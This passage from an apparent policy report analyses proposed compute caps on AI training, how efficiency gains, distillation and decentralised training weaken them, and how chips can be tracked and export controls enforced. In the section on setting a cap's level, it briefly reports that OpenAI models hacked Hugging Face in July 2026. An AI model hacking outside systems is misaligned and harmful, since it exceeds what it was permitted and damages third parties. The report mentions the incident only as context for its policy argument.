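Anthropic also had no clear route of appeal. The executive order creates no rights companies can enforce in court, and the export letter came without public criteria for lifting the controls. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for those criteria in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked who would decide, and whether anyone had given the company a chance to fix the problem first.

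If the 14-day limit on temporary restraining orders had applied, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to defend its decision before a judge by 26 June. That was the day it restored approved organisations' access to Mythos 5.

There is some reason to keep the benchmark secret, since it could show hostile governments which attacks American officials worry about most. Keeping an unclassified procedure secret seems harder to justify when the largest companies have already read it. Smaller developers complained about this, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A start-up can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know the rules, an objection Stan (2026) puts well in the headline *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

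Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the government treated Anthropic fairly. Anthropic received an order with threats of prosecution, while OpenAI received a request about a model of similar capability. The difference could have innocent explanations, since Fable 5 was already public and the administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns. But the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, which led some observers to suspect the government was targeting the company. Without published criteria, neither outsiders nor the next developer can tell which explanation is right.

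## Compute limits: capping the size or pace of AI training

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of calculation a developer may use to train a model, however safe the model seems. Enforcing it doesn't require judging whether a model is dangerous, which a licensing agency has to do with tests that are still poor.

People often confuse caps with other measures that use the same units. A threshold only triggers a duty, so a large developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in California must publish documents about it but may still go on to 10²⁷. An export control restricts who abroad may receive chips or models, but doesn't limit how many chips a domestic company can buy. A limit on ownership restricts how many chips someone may hold, whatever they use them for, so it could affect a weather service that doesn't train chatbots.

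### What a cap can count

| What the cap limits | Example of a rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | No model may take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train | Any number of experiments and smaller runs |
| A company's research compute | At most 40% of a company's compute may go to research | More research whenever the company buys more chips |
| Speed | No system may run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second | A slow run that lasts for years |
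| Yearly growth | The largest run may at most double each year | Everything companies can already do |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage, because otherwise a country could have built more ships. Similarly, a cap on single training runs alone would not limit a company's total compute. At the three companies for which estimates exist, final runs took less than a quarter of research spending on compute, so most of their research could continue under such a cap.

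Processors differ too much in speed for a cap on processor hours to work well, though it would be the simplest cap to write. An hour on an H100 can do roughly a thousand times as much as an hour on a laptop's main processor. At 40% utilisation, a million hours comes to about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP on NVIDIA's 2020 A100 chip, 1.4 × 10²⁴ on the H100 and 3.2 × 10²⁴ on the newer B200. A limit of a million GPU-hours would therefore have become seven times looser within a few years with no change in the law, and it would have been hardest on universities with old chips.

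A cap in FLOP limits the number of operations instead of the training time, so a developer can't get more training under the cap by using faster chips. It still needs a rule about number formats, since an operation on 8-bit numbers takes less computation than one on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues propose counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation then counts as one, and a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two.

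### A low cap: 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, which the United States and China would lead, divides training runs by size:

- Nobody may carry out a run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report its plans beforehand and give officials supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only training methods from an approved list.
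- A run below 10²² needs neither a report nor permission.

The limit on further training is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and also applies to models that existed before the treaty. By the paper's count, 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already existed in mid-2025, many with open weights. No treaty could stop people from running the open-weight models, so this limit is meant to prevent large improvements to them. It would not stop someone from removing a model's safeguards.

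The treaty would also require owners to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The authors calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train a model without the required approval quite easily, but a prohibited run would take about two years.

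The 10²³ limit on further training offers less protection. By the same arithmetic, a legal, unregistered cluster of sixteen chips would reach it in about 73 days.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly but, like Belfield, they limit compute instead because a developer knows before training how much it will use. They set the ban slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴), which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, to leave a margin for better training methods. They point out that arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels, and that the naval treaty made countries scrap dozens of warships. They also cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but this is a weaker comparison because seismographs abroad can detect a large explosion, while a training run sends out no such signal.

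The treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds for 30 days without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

### A high cap: 10²⁷ FLOP

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes a cap a thousand times higher in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human. He would limit the total computation behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which any AI system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report their figures once they reached 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

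The speed limit equals roughly 100,000 H100s working at their peak. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so ordinary use would be far below the limit. It would matter if thousands of copies worked together as one system. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as one system. A million customers' separate chats presumably would not count.

Aguirre calls total compute a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but one that officials can measure and check. He argues that limits on compute would affect only a few large companies and could probably prevent runaway superintelligence. He doesn't expect them to stop AI that merely matches people across most tasks, and proposes strict liability and licences for those systems. He also concedes that the limits may have to be lowered as methods improve, and that faster hardware would gradually bring smaller clusters, or even single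 chips, under the rules.

The cap of 10²⁷ was supposed to leave room above the largest training runs, but they may already have passed it. It is only twice the size of the training run for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, a developer would have passed 10²⁷ around the end of 2025, although Epoch AI lists no model that large.

### Limits on pace: California and the SAFE draft

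From 1 April 2027, Senator Becker's California bill, SB 27, would cap the share of its compute that a "very large frontier developer" could use for frontier research and development, which includes experiments and running AI agents as well as training. The bill leaves the percentage blank. A company is a very large frontier developer if it spent over $1 billion on such research and development in the past year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), but he didn't name them.

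A company would also have to wait an unspecified period before using a new model to automate its own research. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, and from July 2027 it could restrict the rate of progress in other ways. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

A cap on the share of compute a company uses for research would not fix the amount. Under a 40% limit, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for research, and 800,000 if it bought another million. Companies that now devote more than 40% to research would have to cut back once, but after that their research could grow as fast as their total compute. A company with many customers could also do more research than a rival with few, and either could make room for more research by serving more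 users, perhaps at a loss.

Counting FLOP can understate how much of its compute a company uses for research. If a company uses half its H100s for research with 16-bit numbers and the other half to serve customers with 8-bit numbers, the chips serving customers perform twice as many operations. Research then takes up half the chips but only a third of the operations. Lifland and colleagues criticise the bill for counting operations and letting each developer choose how to measure them. Counting chip-hours, weighted by each chip's speed in one standard format, would work better.

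Lifland and colleagues are more worried about the exemption for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less. A company might avoid the cap by doing its research with smaller models, or by leaving some of it to start-ups that use the company's models and later share the results. Independent checks of companies' accounts would also begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. They nevertheless support the bill, and advised one of its sponsors. They hope it could, "quite optimistically", delay AI development by about a year.

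Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports it too. A year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to support it, but he now thinks waiting is riskier. He reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about capping a fraction of compute. Another new California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

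SB 27 is still a proposal, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026). California laws normally take effect the following January, so to start in April the bill would probably have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could also block the bill. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

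The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would let the federal government limit growth in AI capabilities or in inputs such as compute. Capability limits would be hard to apply before training, so the government would probably have to rely on limiting compute. If the largest training run grew fivefold each year, it would be 125 times as large after three years, but a rule that allowed only annual doubling would limit it to eight times its original size. A single ceiling for all companies would be fairer than limiting each company's growth from its current level, which would protect today's leaders by law.

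### What each cap would stop

The table shows how the proposals would treat new training runs of various sizes. The university projects use the H100 at 40% utilisation.

| New run | FLOP | Draft treaty | Aguirre's caps | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student project: 8 chips for a week, about the size of GPT-2 | 2 × 10²¹ | Free | Free | Exempt |
| University group: 64 chips for three months | 2 × 10²³ | Needs approval | Free | Exempt |
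| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Free | Exempt |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Must be reported | Counts towards the developer's share |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | Must be reported | Counts towards the developer's share |

Most academic projects are probably no bigger than the student's, so none of the proposals would affect them. The university group, however, would have to register its cluster under the treaty and get two governments to approve its run. If the project was meant to try a new training method, it would be ruled out because the method wouldn't be on the approved list.

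Read literally, the draft would also send American and Chinese inspectors to the home of any hobbyist whose training run passed 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI counted 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, and there must be many more above 10²², so inspectors would have a lot of work even if every frontier developer stopped.

### How low should a cap be?

The draft treaty's cap and Aguirre's differ by a factor of a thousand. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow that much in a little over four years. Setting the cap ten times too high or too low would shift the date they reach it by about 17 months.

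Scher and colleagues would rather set the cap too low than too high because they think a cap that is too high would do far more damage. A developer may train a model that can't safely exist, and governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive. A cap that is too low would make the world wait longer than necessary for better models, but people could keep using the ones they already have, so they would lose less than under a ban on AI.

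But that concession also limits what the cap can achieve. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 already existed, and a limit on training would have let the company keep running them. The treaty depends on stopping before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. No one seems to have done so yet, since the harm so far has been limited, but that was easier to assume when the draft came out in 2025.

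The obvious argument against a low cap is that people would lose the benefits of more advanced AI. IFP mentions faster economic growth and new cures for diseases, and says governments should not take a decision to slow AI lightly. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end America's lead. Exceptions for medicine would recover some of the benefits, but less if the most useful medical research came from general models, which the treaty is meant to stop.

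IFP suggests a conditional limit instead. Researchers would first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety research or to getting existing AI into wider use. This would have little downside if the danger never appeared. It would also fit better with public statements by Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others that they would support managing the pace of development. But somebody has to notice the danger in time, so the government would depend on the kind of measurement that a fixed cap is supposed to avoid.

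How low a cap should be also depends on who adopts it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause. It might take somewhat longer if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, because they would have less to copy. But a country that adopted the 10²⁴ cap alone would take on nearly all of its drawbacks for a short delay, so the low cap is reasonable only as part of an international agreement. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to anything of the kind.

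A cap at the size of the largest training run so far would avoid some of these problems. It would allow training at current scales but prevent larger runs, and governments could raise it later if the fears proved exaggerated. Lowering a cap is much harder, because by then the larger models exist and some of their weights may be public. Regulators would first have to find out the size of the largest run, and developers increasingly keep such figures secret.

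## How long a compute limit keeps its effect

A cap limits the calculation that goes into a model, but its supporters care about what the model can do, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation. If this algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. By then, at the rental prices used earlier, the cost would have fallen from $100–210 million to $1–2 million. After a little over eight years, it would take 10²² FLOP, which the hobbyist with eight chips can manage in five weeks.

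Rising efficiency lets a developer stay within a compute limit and still build something the limit was meant to prevent. So does using more compute when the model runs, or copying a stronger model. Spreading a training run over many sites or using faster consumer hardware doesn't lower the amount of compute that counts towards the limit, but it makes it easier to break the limit undetected.

### How fast efficiency rises

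Researchers can only measure efficiency indirectly. They take models with known release dates and test scores, estimate how much compute each one took, and work out how much less the later ones needed for the same score. Companies often keep their compute figures secret, so the estimates vary widely.

The usual figure of a threefold efficiency gain per year comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, twofold to sixfold per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other similar estimates, a guess of about fourfold per year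 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a threefold figure from a study of falling prices for open models.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, since any single test soon becomes too easy. It uses families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods and data. Its central estimate is a factor of six per year, but this ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family is used.

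Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the smallest training run that had reached it so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and a critic replying to the post thought this spread showed the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that developers tune newer models to the tests, but still predicted a thirteenfold fall within a year for one level.

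Anson Ho, who led the studies that found threefold and sixfold gains, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is now a tenfold gain a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

The table repeats the example with each figure.

| Yearly gain | Source | 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ in | 10²⁴ in | 10²² in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
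| 3× | The 2024 study | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 16× | Scher, median | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's numbers are for catching up, which is easier than leading because followers can learn from a stronger model's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained on such outputs. The catch-up rate matters more to a regulator who wants to keep an existing capability scarce, while one who wants to stop anybody from going further needs the rate at the frontier, which is probably lower.

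### Do small training runs benefit as much?

There is good evidence that many efficiency gains don't apply equally at every scale, although the last column of the table is calculated as if they all do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The 2024 study implied that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold rise, even after adding other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

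Their explanation is that the most important improvements help large runs more than small ones. Moving from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer cut the compute they needed by a factor of about 8 for an easy performance target and 29 for a harder one. If that trend continued up to the compute budgets of 2023, an early transformer would have been about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM. On this account, much of what looks like steady invention came from applying a few old ideas at larger scale, and a hobbyist running small models would benefit little.

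I would be wary of basing a law on this, because the experiments were tiny. Epoch AI's review notes that the largest used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for big models depend on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out most of the gains from better data, and anyone can download a well-filtered public dataset. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that improved data explained more of the progress since 2019 than improved model designs did.

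Results from released models also suggest that small training runs have improved a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of academic knowledge fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP (87,000 GPU-hours) to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (1,700 GPU-hours). With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some of these small models probably learned from larger ones, something Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did not allow.

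### Compute that the training total leaves out

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. This uses more compute for each question, but none of it counts as training. In a review, Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. A model trained at a cap of 10²⁶ operations might therefore do as well on those tests as an older kind of model trained with 10²⁷.

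Developers have already shifted compute in this way. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A rule based only on total training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is the better model.

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that this loophole is limited if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time on many chips, because only large data centres can run it that way and a strict regime would already be watching them. If a few chips are enough, the authority would have to monitor ordinary use, which is much harder than monitoring training.

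Distillation gets around a limit on training compute because most of the compute goes into training the teacher model, while the usual way of counting covers only the student's training run. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The $10,000 DeepSeek student shows that the ratio can be far smaller, at least when the student starts from a capable model.

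A cap still restrains distillation, because if nobody may train a teacher model above the cap, student models have nothing better to copy. But many strong teachers have already been released, and students could still copy those under a cap adopted today.

### Training over the internet

Chips in a data centre exchange enormous amounts of data during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that sending the updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over an ordinary home connection, with no special techniques, would take about 5,000 years. Decentralised projects avoid this by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then share a compressed summary of what changed.

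*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used this method for what was then the largest such run. Participants could join and leave freely, and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. The model has 72 billion weights and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Its training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula of 6 × weights × tokens. It performed about as well as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B.

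Grok 4's training run was a thousand times larger than the largest decentralised run, meaning one split across several sites. Decentralised runs have been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so if both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mostly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. Splitting a run also makes it less efficient: going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the compute by a third.

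So decentralised training poses little threat to a cap near the frontier, but more to a low one. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is 20 times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. If the chips use 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume, one permitted, unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach that threshold. Two dozen such clusters working together would need about a month, plus any time lost to slow connections. With 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, both would take about two and a half times as long.

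Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, since each site in a project like Covenant-72B has to hold the whole model. That might work for a while, but a model can also be split between participants. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a run that divided a 100-billion-weight model into 16 parts, so that each participant needed only one A100 chip. The run reached about 65% of data-centre speed, but it stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, less than 10²¹ FLOP, so it demonstrated the technique without producing a useful model.

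Large companies also spread training over several sites, though mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how data centres drawing ten gigawatts in total could carry out a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as large as Grok 4's. Sites that big are hard to hide, so the regulator would mainly need the authority to add together the compute used at each.

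Faster consumer hardware weakens a compute limit more slowly than the other threats do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. At current growth rates, the total power of consumer devices would only double by the mid-2030s.

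Better methods would change that estimate much faster than better phones would. If efficiency tripled every year, matching today's frontier model in four years would take about a thousandth of the world's devices. That is still millions of devices, and most owners would notice if their phones were being used. In Barnett's worst case, a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute would no longer work at all.

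### The frontier moves too

People first feel the effects of efficiency through models they can download. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months in cyber capability, and that models that fit on a personal computer lag it by less than a year. Both estimates are for a world without a compute cap, in which somebody still trains the open model on a large cluster.

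But the followers are catching up to a level the leaders have already passed. Epoch AI's index of frontier capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Their data end in March 2025 and so include few reasoning models, but the results suggest that a company or country with much less compute than its rivals will have trouble leading.

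This makes a fixed threshold for reporting more durable than a fixed cap. As long as the leaders' training runs keep growing, their new models stay above 10²⁶ FLOP and the duties continue to apply to them. Models that match the leaders' capability from a year or two ago, however, can be trained with less compute than the threshold. That is a serious problem only if those older capabilities were already dangerous.

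A cap that binds everybody takes away the advantage of having the most chips, so any company that can afford one run at the limit can compete on methods and data. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a run costs only $1–2 million, and there might be hundreds of such companies to supervise.

The cap would still slow the leaders. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods would raise capabilities by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 at the frontier now. At that rate, the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would have taken nearly two years instead of one. The constant-compute estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the cap might stop most progress or hardly any.

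If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many gains need scale, the slowdown would be greater. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model in which capabilities eventually stop rising after compute stops growing. It also warns that a long-lasting compute limit might push researchers towards methods that work well in small runs, the methods that would weaken the limit most.

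### Keeping the limit up to date

A regulator could keep the limit effective by lowering it on a schedule. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁵ after two to keep the same capability out of reach. The regulator needs the legal power to change the number and a good estimate of how fast efficiency is improving. If it assumes threefold progress a year when the actual rate is tenfold, the cap will be 37 times too high after three years. If it overestimates the rate, the cap will fall too fast and ban a lot of harmless work.

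The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets its ban at a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, though it allows its thresholds to change. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the original limit after one year. At the twentyfold rate that Scher expects for catching up with existing models, they could do so after about four and a half months. The draft is more than a year old, so this is probably already possible.

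A regulator could monitor the pace of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected within two or three months that the pace had doubled, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. That is accurate enough to prompt an investigation, but not to lower a cap automatically. Each reduction would also subject more people to the cap. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell by two-thirds a year would reach the hobbyist's 10²² in a little over four years.

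Distillation needs a different fix, which is to add the compute used to train the teacher, and any earlier teachers, to the student's total. A 10²² FLOP student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would then count as slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This would be fairly easy to enforce when a company distils its own models, because an inspector could check its records. It would be much harder when the student's developer has quietly collected answers from another company's API, because the regulator would need the API's usage logs to notice, and the two companies might be in different countries.

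If a rule counted a larger model's training compute towards any model trained on its output, regulators would also have to decide how much of that output a model must learn from before the rule applies. Chatbot text is all over the internet, so almost any new language model has learned something from a larger one, and a strict rule would treat every student project as a frontier model. A sensible rule would probably apply only if the developer deliberately trained on a large quantity of the larger model's output, but officials would then have to prove intent or set another threshold.

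Capability tests would avoid these questions about ancestry, and they are the only one of these remedies that could directly detect a small model made unexpectedly powerful by better methods or long reasoning. The regulator would have to find such models, get access to them and decide how much compute to allow during the test, since a model that fails a task after a minute of reasoning may succeed after a day. The testing difficulties described under licensing also apply. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Tests also come after training, so they can't replace a limit meant to stop a model from being built.

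The most ambitious remedy is to slow the spread of methods. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would need some restrictions on research into general capabilities and decentralised training. Plan A would do almost the opposite and make companies publish the research behind their models, so that no single company or country could dominate. Under a fixed cap, publication would help everyone get more out of the permitted compute.

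Someone would have to judge which methods are too dangerous to share, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this would often be impossible in advance. An improvement that matters enormously in a large run can look unremarkable in a small one, even to its inventor. The same finding means that compute limits would slow the discovery of such methods without anyone having to review papers, but only if the limits covered large experiments as well as the final training run.

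## Tracking chips and checking what they do

A cap on compute works only if somebody can tell when a developer exceeds it. The authority needs to know who makes and buys AI chips, where the chips are, who rents them and what they are computing. Tools for counting and locating chips are mostly ready, but those for checking a computation are still experimental and more likely to expose innocent people's data.

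### Makers and buyers

A chip registry would record each AI chip at the factory and every later change of owner. Starting one would be fairly easy because TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips and only a few companies design them. IFP's recommendation is less ambitious. It wants the Commerce Department to stay informed about sales of American chips.

An export rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 gives some idea of what a government can already require. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department no longer presumes that it will refuse licences to export NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. It decides case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including these:

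- The exporter may send China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- The buyer must check its own customers' identities and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- The application must list any remote users who are based in, or whose parent company is based in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

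The department expected only about 100 extra applications a year, so officials can read each one. But these conditions apply to a single trade route, and an American company that buys the same chips for use in the United States doesn't have to meet any of them.

Smugglers bypass licensing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China. If those chips were in one place, they could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, four times the size of Grok 4's.

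The low end of the range is fairly well supported, since indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. In November 2025, for example, the US Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to ANI's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*. The House select committee on China called another case, in 2026, a "wake-up call", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The rest of the estimate has to account for undetected smuggling. Even the size of China's total chip stock is uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered.

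Informants could help. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) would reward and protect whistleblowers who report export violations. The U.S. Senate passed it in May 2026, but the House has not yet done so.

### Where the chips are

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but the inspectors need access. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, some of which need little or no access to the site.

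The main way to check a chip's location remotely is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets its answer in 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay it but not speed it up.

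The smuggler could extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server, though chip designers can make this difficult. Disconnecting the chip is much easier. A chip that stops responding might have been smuggled, but it might also be broken or belong to a customer who keeps the machine offline for security, so someone still has to go and check.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends this combination of electronic checks and physical inspections. It describes the cost as feasible but not trivial, and predicts that the checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also argues that the checks have significant shortcomings and that these have received too little attention.

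The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted the chips. This could be an electronic location check, but "periodic" audits of the buyer's site would also count. Rehman objects that unless audits are random or at very short notice, the buyer can move the evidence first. This is a good objection, and Commerce could deal with it in the detailed rules.

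The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could of course track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing, but CSET's findings make his account plausible. NVIDIA also objects to kill switches in chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, points out that the bill says it may not be read as requiring one.

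On 8 December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included the act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the act becomes law, the government will learn where American chips are abroad, but nothing about chips in Virginia or Texas, where an American compute cap would mostly have to work.

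### Who rents them

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without failing a location check, because the chips never move. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes this workaround and describes a system that could address it. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would confirm the notification before renting them large amounts of compute.

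The board considers this technically feasible, and cloud companies already keep the necessary rental records. A customer who rents under several names is harder to detect. Ten shell companies, each using a different provider, could rent 2,900 H100s apiece and together have enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The authority would have to find out who owned the companies and add up their rentals. Splitting a run makes it less efficient, which deters some evasion but doesn't prevent it.

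### What they are computing

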